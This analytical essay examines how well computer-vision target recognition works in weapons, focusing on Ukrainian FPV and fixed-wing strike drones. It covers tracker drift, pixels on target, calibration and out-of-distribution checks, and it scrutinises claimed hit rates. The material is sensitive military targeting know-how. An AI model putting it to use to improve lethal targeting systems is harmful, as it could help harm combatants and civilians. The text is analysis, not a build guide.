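The most direct remedy is to train on more varied pictures, and there is strong evidence that this works. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained a network on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It scored 76 percent on ImageNet, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet's own pictures. On the ObjectNet photographs, the new network scored about 72 percent and the older one about 33.

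Training on more varied data makes more conditions familiar, but not all of them. The same network recognized only 88 percent of handwritten digits, fewer than a very simple program trained for that task, because its enormous training set contained hardly any pictures like them.

Military pictures are similarly scarce. Defense One points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from many angles, but that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get. A force may have many satellite images of a target but almost none taken from a diving drone. Eight viewing angles, three sensors, five kinds of weather, four seasons and five backgrounds make 2,400 combinations, so a hundred pictures of each would mean 240,000 pictures for a single type of vehicle. A network can often handle conditions that lie between familiar ones, so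 it doesn't need every combination, but developers have to test the limits of this ability.

Maven shows the advantage of having users who can report mistakes. Soldiers told Probasco that they noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The programme ran in 90-day cycles of development and testing. Probasco gives no scores from before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Such feedback is harder to get from a one-way weapon, because the seeker is usually destroyed and its pictures are lost unless it transmitted them.

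Developers can sometimes adapt a detector to new conditions using unlabelled pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, trained a detector on clear street scenes and tested it in simulated fog, where its average precision was about 19. They then added unlabelled foggy pictures to the training and used a method to reduce the network's use of features that differ between clear and foggy scenes. The score rose to about 28. This was a large gain for unlabelled pictures, but the detector still missed or misplaced many objects.

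Computer-generated images can fill gaps where real pictures don't exist. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2017) trained a car detector on 200,000 images from a video game. On a separate set of real photographs, it did better than the same kind of detector trained on about 3,000 real street scenes. The advantage came from the larger number of synthetic images, which were easy to produce because the game supplied the labels.

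Chen and colleagues compared two car detectors on the same set of real street scenes. One trained on 10,000 game images had an average precision of about 30, as did one trained on real photographs from a different camera and city. Moving from one set of real pictures to another can thus lower accuracy as much as moving from a game to reality. Training with unlabelled pictures from the new streets as well raised both scores to about 39.

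Altering real pictures is even cheaper, but the gains can be modest. Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training photographs in the styles of different paintings to make texture a less dependable clue, then trained the detector on both the altered and original photographs. Its score on damaged images of street scenes rose from about 12 to 17, recovering only about a fifth of the points lost to the damage.

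Synthetic images have a further limit when the targets are weapons. An artist can model a car accurately because cars are familiar. But if intelligence staff have only two photographs of a new missile launcher, the computer model will contain guesses about its other sides, and the network will learn those guesses. Testing the network on images made from the same computer model will not reveal which guesses are wrong. StormBreaker's simulation had predicted better performance than the bomb achieved, and a recogniser trained on synthetic images likewise needs to be tested on real ones.

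### Recalibration and detecting unfamiliar pictures

Recalibration is meant to correct the confidence scores without changing the answers. The simplest version divides every raw score by the same number before the software converts the scores to confidences. In the missile example, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.91 to 0.69, and "missile" is still the top answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this very effective. On a test with 100 categories of object, it cut one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

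That correction succeeded on pictures of the same kind as those used to choose it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) corrected networks on ordinary pictures and then tested them on increasingly damaged ones. The correction became less reliable as the damage increased. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks was more reliable, though it also got worse with damage, and running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

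Suppose the Air Force recalibrated its recogniser on overhead pictures, so that a score of 0.9 became 0.25. The scores would then match how often the recogniser was right about those pictures, but it would be no more accurate, and with a cut-off of 0.8 it would accept nothing. If the old scores had matched its accuracy on slanted pictures, the same correction would make it reject good answers there. A correction based on an even mixture of overhead and slanted pictures would turn 0.9 into about 0.58, which is too high for overhead pictures and too low for slanted ones.

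Another approach is to add a separate check that rejects unfamiliar pictures before the weapon acts on the recogniser's answer. If the check rejected 95 percent of the overhead pictures, whether the recogniser's answers were right or wrong, about five of the 100 answers would remain, one right and four wrong. The check would prevent about 71 wrong attacks and 24 correct ones. This would be valuable in a town, but it would not enable the weapon to attack missiles from above. If the check also rejected 5 percent of familiar pictures, it would slightly lower the hit rate in familiar conditions.

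Building such a check is hard because a simple statistical measure can miss ways in which a picture is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate how typical a picture was of a collection of animals and vehicles. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more typical than the pictures of animals and vehicles. Fog is difficult for a different reason. It thickens gradually, so the designer has to decide how much fog is too much.

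A rejection is also useful only if the weapon can then do something else. While a drone is still circling, a pilot can look at the picture or the drone can approach from another side, so a mistaken rejection causes only a short delay. In the last second of a dive, it usually makes the attack fail.

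## Ukraine's first-person-view drones: poor cameras, small computers and lost locks

By 2025, more than 500 Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Pilots fly most of them over a radio link, and they lose many when a jammer or a hill blocks the signal. Last-mile targeting lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot, but the software has to run on a computer cheap enough to be destroyed with the drone. It also has to work with the picture from the drone's wide-angle camera, which on a typical FPV drone shows a tank 500 metres away as two or three pixels across.

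### One attack from selection to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, the company that also demonstrated its system to CSIS. The pilot flew the drone by hand, watching its camera picture on a monitor, and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car, correcting its course all the way. The computer handles the last 500 metres of a flight, which take 20 seconds at 90 kilometres an hour.

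CSIS describes similar steps for the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. The pilot searches using an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, confirms the target by eye and switches on the lock. If the radio link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of the vehicle. Otherwise the drone flies on to the point it locked on to.

In *Robot war is delayed*, VGI-9's developers explain to the Ukrainian journalists Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko how the software works. It takes a picture from the camera, filters it and brings out the outlines. A neural network then picks out the object and its movement, and the software works out how the drone should turn. It repeats these steps until impact, allowing for wind, the weight of the load and the target's speed.

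The pilot chooses the target, so the drone doesn't have to search the landscape for one, but the pilot sees the same poor picture and may mark a bush by mistake.

### Following pixels and finding the object again

The simplest systems follow a patch of pixels. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares them to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. As the drone closes from 500 to 100 metres, the target becomes five times as wide in the picture, so the stored patch soon stops matching unless the software replaces it with a newer one. Each replacement can add a small error. If each one shifts the patch a tenth of a pixel to the left, 30 replacements a second would move it three pixels a second. Its centre would leave a vehicle 13 pixels wide after about two seconds, and one 2.5 pixels wide in less than half a second. Replacing the patch less often slows the drift,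 but the old patch then fits the growing target less well.

Shadow causes a different error. Suppose a vehicle's bonnet has a brightness of 120 and the ground around it 80. If the vehicle drives into shade that halves the light, the bonnet drops to 60, and software that compares raw brightness will match the stored 120 to sunlit ground, at 80, rather than to the vehicle. Better software removes the overall brightness and compares the pattern of light and dark, so uniform shade does little harm. Under trees, though, bands of light slide across the vehicle as it moves, which changes the pattern too.

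If the vehicle passes behind a tree, the software's best match may be the tree. Once the software stores a new patch from the tree, it no longer has a record of the vehicle.

A recogniser can recover from a lost lock because it looks for a kind of object instead of a stored image patch. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes in his software was the ability to recognise a target as it passes through shadows or treelines. If a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is hidden for three seconds and doesn't turn, it will reappear about 40 metres further on, and a recogniser that searches there can find it again.

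The recogniser can also miss the lorry or pick up something else. To be recognised, the lorry has to belong to a category in the training data and cover enough pixels. The Fourth Law told NPR that its categories were vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects, so a bunker would presumably need a patch tracker. If two lorries drive into a wood and one comes out, the recogniser can identify it as a lorry but not as the one the pilot chose. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that trees also cause errors and that the software can mistake puddles with metallic reflections for vehicles.

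An outside observer sometimes cannot tell which kind of failure has happened. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition that locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The footage would look the same whether the tracked patch had drifted or a recogniser had switched objects.

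### How many pixels the target covers

The number of pixels on target follows from simple geometry:

pixels across the target = picture width in pixels × target width / (2 × distance × tan(half the angle of view))

A camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip of ground twice as wide as the strip's distance from the camera. At 500 metres, a picture 720 pixels wide covers 1,000 metres, or about 1.4 metres per pixel. A tank, roughly 3.5 metres wide, spans about 2.5 pixels.

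The usual test of whether that is enough comes from John Johnson, a US Army researcher who in 1958 measured how much detail people needed to make out military targets through night-vision equipment. He measured detail as the number of pairs of dark and light lines an observer could distinguish across the target's smaller dimension. For a 50 percent chance of success, observers needed about one pair to detect that something was there, four to recognise it as, say, a tank rather than a lorry, and 6.4 to identify the model. Each pair takes at least two pixels, so the Johnson criteria come to about 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

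| Distance | Pixels across a 3.5-metre vehicle | Time left at 90 km/h | What the Johnson criteria allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 2.5 | 20 s | Detection |
| 300 m | 4.2 | 12 s | Detection |
| 150 m | 8.4 | 6 s | Recognition |
| 100 m | 12.6 | 4 s | Recognition, almost identification |
| 50 m | 25 | 2 s | Identification |

Even these distances are optimistic. A 95 percent chance of recognition takes about twice as much detail as a 50 percent chance, and the camera captures that much only about 80 metres from the target, three seconds before impact. Johnson used the target's smaller dimension, so all the distances shrink by about a third for a tank seen from the front, which is only about 2.3 metres high.

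Johnson tested people, not neural networks, so his criteria are a guide to how much information the picture contains. A tracker can follow a speck without recognising it, and movement also helps, because a speck that crosses a field is unlikely to be a bush. But no software can find the shape of a hull in two or three pixels, where a tank, a shed and a delivery van may look the same.

Published recognition ranges disagree. CSIS reports that developers have extended target recognition from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But a drone manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that FPV cameras were not good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres. A tank at 1 kilometre covers 1.3 pixels on the camera in the table, which is consistent with the manufacturer's account.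 The longer ranges would require a sharper camera or a narrower view, unless "recognition" means locking on to something that the pilot has already identified by other means.

Jamming makes the problem worse because a pilot who expects a jammer has to lock on before the drone comes within its range. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres. Beyond that range, this camera puts about four pixels or fewer on a tank, so the pilot can see that something is there but probably cannot tell what it is, unless a reconnaissance drone with a better camera has already identified it.

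### Noise, blur and a small computer

Even 720 pixels overstates the detail in an analogue camera's picture. Analogue video carries each line of the picture as a continuous signal, which a chip later divides into pixels. Using more pixels doesn't restore any fine detail that the camera or its wiring has already smoothed away. Many analogue cameras also build a picture from two sets of lines recorded a fiftieth or a sixtieth of a second apart. If the drone turns between them, the edges of a vehicle come out jagged.

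If a gust turns the drone at 60 degrees a second and the shutter is open for a hundredth of a second, each point in the middle of the picture blurs across nearly four pixels. The tank at 500 metres is only 2.5 pixels wide, so it fades into the ground on either side. Many cheap digital cameras record the picture line by line, so motor vibration can bend straight edges into waves. Compression, which shrinks digital video for sending or storage, discards much of the fine variation within each square block of pixels, and a distant tank fits inside one block.

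A network trained on sharp pictures may have learned to depend on details such as wheels, the edge of a turret or a gun barrel. A barrel 20 centimetres thick covers less than one pixel in the drone's picture at 100 metres. Shrinking the training pictures until their tanks are equally small does not reproduce the drone's view, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes noise. The network is then trained on clean images of small tanks but used on noisy ones, a mismatch called distribution shift. Digitally degrading photographs halved a detector's score in tests by Michaelis and colleagues, even though most of the objects in them were much larger than a dozen pixels.

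Combat footage is more realistic, but it may not match what the onboard computer receives. Radio static degrades the video on the pilot's screen, while a computer wired to the camera gets the video before transmission. Recordings from the pilot's end therefore contain static that won't be in the network's input during flight. Those recordings also tend to break up as the drone nears the ground and the radio link weakens, so the closest and most detailed views are probably the scarcest.

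The onboard computer then limits how much of the picture the software can use. The drone can't rely on a remote data centre, because last-mile targeting matters most after the link is lost. The Kyiv Independent reports a price of roughly $70 for The Fourth Law's vision module, which CSIS describes as including the camera. For many networks, halving the width and height of the picture cuts the computing to about a quarter, but it also shrinks the tank at 100 metres from 13 pixels to six, below Johnson's level for recognition. Processing only a small window around the target keeps the detail, but the software then can't detect anything outside it, including a vehicle that has just come out from behind a tree.

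A slow computer also makes the tracker more likely to lose its lock. When a drone turns at 60 degrees a second and its computer processes 30 pictures a second, the target shifts about 13 pixels in the image between pictures. At ten pictures a second it shifts nearly 40 pixels, so the tracker has to search a much larger area, which contains more objects it could mistake for the target.

Ukraine's hundreds of drone makers use different components. Oleksandr Soloshchenko, chief engineer at the drone maker General Chereshnya, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that guidance software works only with particular flight controllers, and that engineers have to integrate it again whenever the components change. A good result with one maker's drone therefore doesn't guarantee the same result with another's.

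### What the hit-rate claims count

Claimed hit rates for guided FPV drones tend to be about 80 percent. Kyiv Independent reports Azhnyuk's claim that, according to preliminary results, one brigade using his products raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. In a July 2024 Reuters report carried by Kyiv Post, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at the government's defence technology cluster, Brave1, put the strike rate at 30 to 50 percent for most FPV units and as low as 10 percent for new pilots. He predicted about 80 percent for drones with AI.

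Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of an article by the technology writer David Hambling, compares the developers' 80 percent with the experience of a drone unit commander called Michael. He said a skilled pilot with a good, properly configured drone can do as well. His unit had tried AI guidance "a couple of times", with inconclusive results.

| Who gives the figures | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
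|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officers and manufacturers |
| Azhnyuk, in Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |
| Makarchuk, in Kyiv Post | 30–50%, new pilots 10% | About 80% | Forecast |
| Michael, in Euromaidan Press | About 80% for a skilled pilot with a good drone | No figure | A couple of tests |

The size of the gain depends largely on the baseline. Raising the hit rate to 80 percent is a fourfold improvement from 20 percent, but only a 1.6-fold improvement from 50. There might be no gain over the pilots Michael has in mind. Jamming had also been lowering manual hit rates, so the baseline was changing. A fair comparison would require guided and manual drones to attack similar targets in the same weeks.

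None of these accounts defines an attempt precisely. Hambling reports that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. If 80 percent of the drones that arrive hit the target, then at most 40 percent of those launched would hit it, and 40 percent is the middle of Makarchuk's range for drones flown by hand.

Jamming can also hide the result of an attack. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian firm that had sold over 15,000 units of its targeting software, admitted in Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* that his company could not always confirm strikes visually because there is so much jamming around valuable targets. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on logistics targets. If 100 attacks produced 40 confirmed hits, 10 confirmed misses and 50 cases where the picture cut out before impact,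 the hit rate would be 80 percent among attacks with a known result, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent.

Units may also save guided drones for favourable conditions. If pilots hit 60 percent of targets on open roads and 10 percent in woods, and a fifth of their attacks are on open roads, their overall hit rate is 20 percent. If the same pilots then received drones with a new module that does nothing, and used them only on open roads, those drones would hit 60 percent of their targets.

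Azhnyuk's brigade may well have improved a great deal, but the Kyiv Independent does not report the number of attacks. If the 80 percent came from 16 hits in 20 attacks, the 95 percent confidence interval would be 56 to 94 percent. That is still far above 20 percent, so chance alone is less likely to explain the difference than a change in targets, pilots or counting.

Most of the favourable figures come from sources with a stake in the technology. Azhnyuk sells the modules, and Brave1 exists to promote Ukrainian defence technology. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

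The unfavourable evidence also has weaknesses. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Volkov found it most useful when the target was already burning and clearly visible. These are impressions from a few units in 2024 and 2025, unsupported by counts. The manufacturer who called the technology raw in Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko's article appears again, unnamed, in ISW's assessment, so the two publications count as one source on that point.

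Some of the disappointment came from bad products. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of Twist Robotics, says Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, and that interest had collapsed by June. He blames a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and says soldiers configured them badly. Sakharchuk sells a competing system, but VGI-9's developers gave a similar explanation, saying that many of the 40-odd Ukrainian teams in the field rushed out unfinished products.

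Differences in targets may help explain why the two sets of accounts disagree. Michael's unit could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. He still thought the function could be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Other soldiers told Euromaidan Press that it works best on flat, open ground. If a system hit 80 percent of vehicles on a bare road but very few in a wood, its maker could be satisfied with it even though a brigade fighting in woodland was disappointed. One anonymous operator told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that the function was still worth using because his chances of a hit would be much lower without it.

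### Why fibre-optic drones competed so well

A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands out and the camera picture back. A radio jammer cannot break that link, and the pilot sees the target until impact. ISW points out that wire-guided weapons have existed for decades. Russia began to gain an advantage from these drones in mid-2024, and later used them in retaking most of the ground Ukraine had captured in Kursk.

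Their main advantage is that they avoid jamming along the whole route. Last-mile targeting helps only a drone that has already come close enough for the pilot to see and select a target. One operator told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that under heavy jamming a drone won't get that far, although guidance does help when a hill or the curve of the earth blocks the signal. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by ISW said in 2024 that Russian forces had placed jammers along the front line instead of only near the targets, so pilots had trouble keeping contact from launch.

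In an invented example, jammers along the front stop 30 of every 100 radio-controlled drones, and a jammer beside the target would cut the link to another 40. Broken cables stop 10 of every 100 fibre-optic drones in the same example.

| Type of drone | Get close to the target | Can finish the attack | Hit rate from there | Hits per 100 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, flown by hand | 70 | 30 | 80% | 24 |
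| Radio with last-mile targeting | 70 | 70 | 70% | 49 |
| Fibre-optic, flown by hand | 90 | 90 | 80% | 72 |

Last-mile targeting doubles the number of hits in this example, but fibre produces even more. Even a lock that never failed would produce only 70 hits, because 30 drones never get close enough to use it.

A fibre-optic link also leaves target recognition to the pilot. Igor Raikov, a platoon commander in the Khartiia Brigade, said that Russian forces had become so good at hiding that only a human could pick them out. His operators were concentrating on fibre-optic and ordinary radio drones. A pilot can also aim for a weak point on a tank, which Brave1 acknowledged the guidance systems did poorly. Recognition software may also need retraining when the trees come into leaf, whereas a pilot does not.

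Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic drones were far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual cases. No published hit rates appear to allow a direct comparison, so his judgement rests on what armies chose to buy and use. Those choices are reasonable evidence, because Russia and Ukraine were both losing drones to jamming and both expanded their use of fibre, but they also reflect how easy fibre drones are to produce.

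The fibre-optic cable limits range, adds weight and can snag or break. Oleksiy Babenko, the head of the drone maker Vyriy, said fibre covers 10, 15 or even 20 kilometres, and argued that guidance systems are for longer flights. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells guided drones, but the range limit is real. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, writes that a Vyriy FPV drone with AI terminal guidance reportedly hit a Russian logistics target 110 kilometres away.

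### Cameras, footage and trials by late 2026

The best public evidence of progress is a trial that Ukraine's government announced in September 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six teams passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

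A pass says little about any one product. If a system hits with probability p and attempts are independent, its chance of at least two hits in three is:

3p² − 2p³

A system that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing, and one that hits 80 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance. From two hits in three attempts, we can conclude at 90 percent confidence only that a system's hit rate is at least about 20 percent. The group result is more informative. If all seven systems hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about 6 percent of such trials, so as a group they were probably better than that under the conditions of the test.

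Those conditions were still harder than the products that soldiers complained about would have faced, because the target was moving and 500 metres away. Neither the ministry's account nor LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) mentions jamming, tree cover or a camouflaged target, so the trial offers no evidence about the woodland failures.

Sharper cameras explain part of the progress. A picture 1,920 pixels wide, with the same 90-degree view, would put almost seven pixels on a tank at 500 metres, which is close to Johnson's level for recognition. In a commentary for 24 Канал, Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian firm PG Robotics, claims that its Lucky Shot drone can lock on at 1,000 metres, or up to 1,500 in good weather. He says field tests and combat have confirmed this, but doesn't give the number of attempts. With a 90-degree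 view, a camera would need a picture about 4,600 pixels wide to put eight pixels on a tank at 1,000 metres. The drone presumably has a narrower view, or locks on to a target that the pilot has identified and the software has not. A narrower view gives more detail, but a sudden turn can more easily throw the target out of the picture.

Plaksin argues that designers have to plan the camera, the digital link and the guidance software together, instead of adding a module to a finished drone. He points out that the more heavily jammers protect a target, the better the link must be for the pilot to see it at all. Digital video avoids the static of an analogue link, but it tends to freeze or cut out when the signal gets too weak, while an analogue picture usually gets worse gradually. CSIS found that analogue video remained in wide use because it was cheap and reliable.

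Developers also have far more combat footage. The Fourth Law's network trains on hours of it, according to NPR, and dozens of Ukrainian units use the company's autonomous drone. Bondar, however, told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's footage came from cheap analogue cameras. She said a network trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but no one had yet solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. As better cameras arrive, the old footage resembles the new pictures less, so developers have to collect more.

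The pilot still has to make the choice that such a network cannot make. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert expects drones to need an operator in the short and medium term, even when they can find a lost target again without help. He warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. It gives neither the starting number nor the number of launches, so it is unclear how many more strikes there were. The increase could also have come entirely from more launches, with no improvement in the hit rate.

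## Ukraine's longer-range strike drones in 2026: where image guidance does better

The best evidence that image guidance can work in combat comes from occupied Ukraine, where drones began hitting Russian supply lorries in large numbers in spring 2026. These drones have wings and fly much farther than FPV drones. Ukraine calls such attacks "middle strikes". Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* places the strikes 25 to 200 kilometres behind the front and dates the start of the campaign against lorries to early April.

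In June 2025, ISW judged that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived. Thirteen months later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argued that AI terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem, first on FPV drones and then on fixed-wing ones.

### The Hornet and the last seconds without a link

The best known of these drones is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a reprint of a France 24 investigation, describes a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan that costs about $6,000 and can strike at 200 kilometres an hour. The maker does not disclose even the drone's general specifications (Shumlianskyi, 2026, *American Hornet*), so outsiders cannot calculate how many pixels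 a lorry occupies in its camera image.

A drone far from its pilot tends to lose a direct radio link as it descends, because hills and the curve of the earth block the signal. Over flat ground, the greatest distance at which an antenna on the ground can reach it is roughly:

distance in kilometres = 4.1 × √(height in metres)

A direct link reaches at most about 58 kilometres when the drone is at 200 metres, the height at which one Russian blogger says Hornets patrol, and 13 kilometres when it is at 10 metres. A drone attacking a road 50 kilometres away would therefore lose a direct link during its dive even if nobody jammed it. A relay or a satellite link can extend the range, but a jammer on the lorry may still cut the signal at the end of the dive.

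To finish the attack, the Hornet's software examines the picture from the forward camera, recognises military targets and can steer the drone to a hit after the pilot loses contact, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Videos show a red square around a lorry before the drone dives. The Hornet therefore seems to recognise targets as well as track them.

Accounts differ on whether the drone or its operator chooses which lorry to hit. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the drone can select a target without a link to its pilot, but added that the exact role of AI remains unclear. *Logistic Lockdown*, a paper from the Italian think tank CeSI, says a human operator has to approve each attack. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment. Both accounts could be right if the drone can choose the target but its crews normally do.

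### What 130 located strikes can show

Tochnyi, a group that analyses public footage, worked out the locations of 55 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in April and 130 in May. The May total may be higher, because the Kyiv Independent published the figure while the count was still rising. Shevko (2026), in *Ukrainian drones threaten Russian supply routes across occupied territories*, puts the January count at one and says the newer drones hit moving targets 30 to 150 kilometres behind the front.

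The count shows that Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit vehicles at these distances in combat over weeks, which is much better evidence than a demonstration or a trial with three attempts. Wrecks are further evidence. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv's Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* reports at least 45 burnt lorries beside two highways, and its researchers confirmed the locations of 28 attack sites.

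But the count includes only hits, because units publish videos of their successes and seldom of their misses. Without the number of launches, the hit rate is unknown. The 130 hits on lorries in May could have come from 160 launches, a rate of 81 percent, or from 1,300, a rate of 10 percent.

CeSI describes attacks in which one drone stops a lorry and others finish it off, so 130 strikes could also mean far fewer than 130 destroyed lorries. Missing footage, however, lowers the count of strikes. NDTV's *How Ukraine's Latest Drone Strategy Is Targeting Russia's Supply Lines*, which relays a CNN report, says that many attacks probably went undocumented.

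Two other figures need similar care. A Russian channel that analyses Ukrainian drones credits the Hornet with a "success rate above 80%", according to France 24. Russian observers can count only the drones they see and may miss many that crash on the way, although they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an enemy weapon. *AI drones* (Events in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the French analyst Clément Molin estimated that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles on key roads. That figure measures the effect on traffic rather than the drones' reliability, since even drones that never missed would hit a small share of vehicles if Ukraine launched few of them.

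### Shield AI's claim of 75 percent

The American company Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that pilots drones and other aircraft. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* reports a claim by its president, Ryan Tseng, that munitions assisted by Hivemind hit their targets 75 percent of the time or more in real conflicts. (A company announcement from May 2026 gives the title of president to Brandon Tseng.)

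This rate would be excellent if it were measured per launch against moving vehicles, but much less surprising if it were measured per arrival against buildings. Aviation Week's summary of the claim does not specify which rate is meant or how many attacks it covers. If it is based on 15 hits in 20 attacks, the 95 percent interval is 51 to 91 percent. The company sells the software, and no independent audit appears to be public.

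The figure also covers more than terminal guidance. In May, Shield AI (2026) said that Hivemind handles navigation, coordination and execution while people keep control of strike decisions. Better navigation could raise a strike rate even if the final approach stayed the same. In June, after a demonstration in Spain, Shield AI (2026) announced that the next phase, on a strike drone called Ruta in Ukraine, would examine repeatability and reliability. Hivemind's reliability on Ruta had therefore not yet been established. The aircraft in the Spanish test, an interceptor made by Destinus, is also called Hornet but is unrelated to the drone that hunts lorries.

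Five Hornets cost about $30,000, less than a sixth of the average price of one StormBreaker bomb, so a Hornet can be worth using even with a success rate much lower than 75 percent.

### Why a lorry on a highway is easier

Near the front, vehicles hide under trees and nets, where FPV trackers often lose them. A fuel tanker on the highway to Crimea drives in the open, where its long outline stands out clearly against plain asphalt, and it has to keep to the road. If a tracker loses a lorry doing 80 kilometres an hour in open country for one second, the lorry could be anywhere within 22 metres, an area of about 1,500 square metres. If the lorry stays in a lane four metres wide, the tracker has only about 90 square metres to search.

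Steadier flight probably helps as well. A fixed-wing aircraft on a long, shallow approach can shake its camera less than a small drone correcting hard for each gust. For the FPV camera in the earlier example, slowing the turn from 60 degrees a second to 10 would cut the blur from nearly four pixels to less than one.

Wind is also harder on a fixed-wing drone because the drone cannot hover to correct its aim. In a crosswind of 36 kilometres an hour, a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour has to point its nose about ten degrees away from its direction of travel, so the software can't just keep the lorry in the centre of the picture.

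The system's training images may also match its targets unusually well. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying the system had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. Russia's army uses a few common types of lorry in large numbers, so developers should have many examples of each. A lorry is also easier for the network to recognise in daylight on a bare road.

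Finally, many of the vehicles on the road are possible targets. The administrator of a Russian motorists' channel told his readers that military vehicles, lorries and fuel tankers made up more than half the traffic on the route to Crimea. False alarms are therefore a smaller problem than they would be where targets are rare, and an operator who confirms the target catches some of the remaining errors.

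### How much of the gain comes from guidance

Several things changed at about the same time. The Azov Corps added Starlink satellite links to its Hornets, which greatly increased their range and resistance to jamming, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Kyiv Independent. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an Azov officer said his unit was striking deeper with basically the same drones it had used nearer the front, after changes to the drones' communications. The added links undercut the claim in RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) that AI guidance removes the need for a link and makes the drones immune to jamming, because crews would have had less reason to fit satellite terminals if that were true.

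Ukraine had also made these strikes easier by attacking radars and air defences first. ACLED's *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026) describes this first phase, which was followed by strikes on vehicles and then on bridges. The bridge attacks created further targets. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* describes lorries in traffic jams at a damaged crossing as "easy prey for drones". A stationary queue is much easier to hit than a moving column with any method of guidance.

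Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces were also flying 28 times as many mid-range strike missions as a year earlier, they told CNN. Commanders told NV that the Hornet had made successful strikes up to ten times as frequent in some areas, but that figure doesn't measure the hit rate.

In an invented example, a better link doubles the number of drones that reach the road, and image guidance raises the hit rate among those drones by half. Together, they triple the number of hits.

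| Equipment | Reach the road, per 100 launches | Hit rate from there | Hits per 100 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old link, flown by hand | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Old link, image guidance | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Better link, flown by hand | 80 | 50% | 40 |
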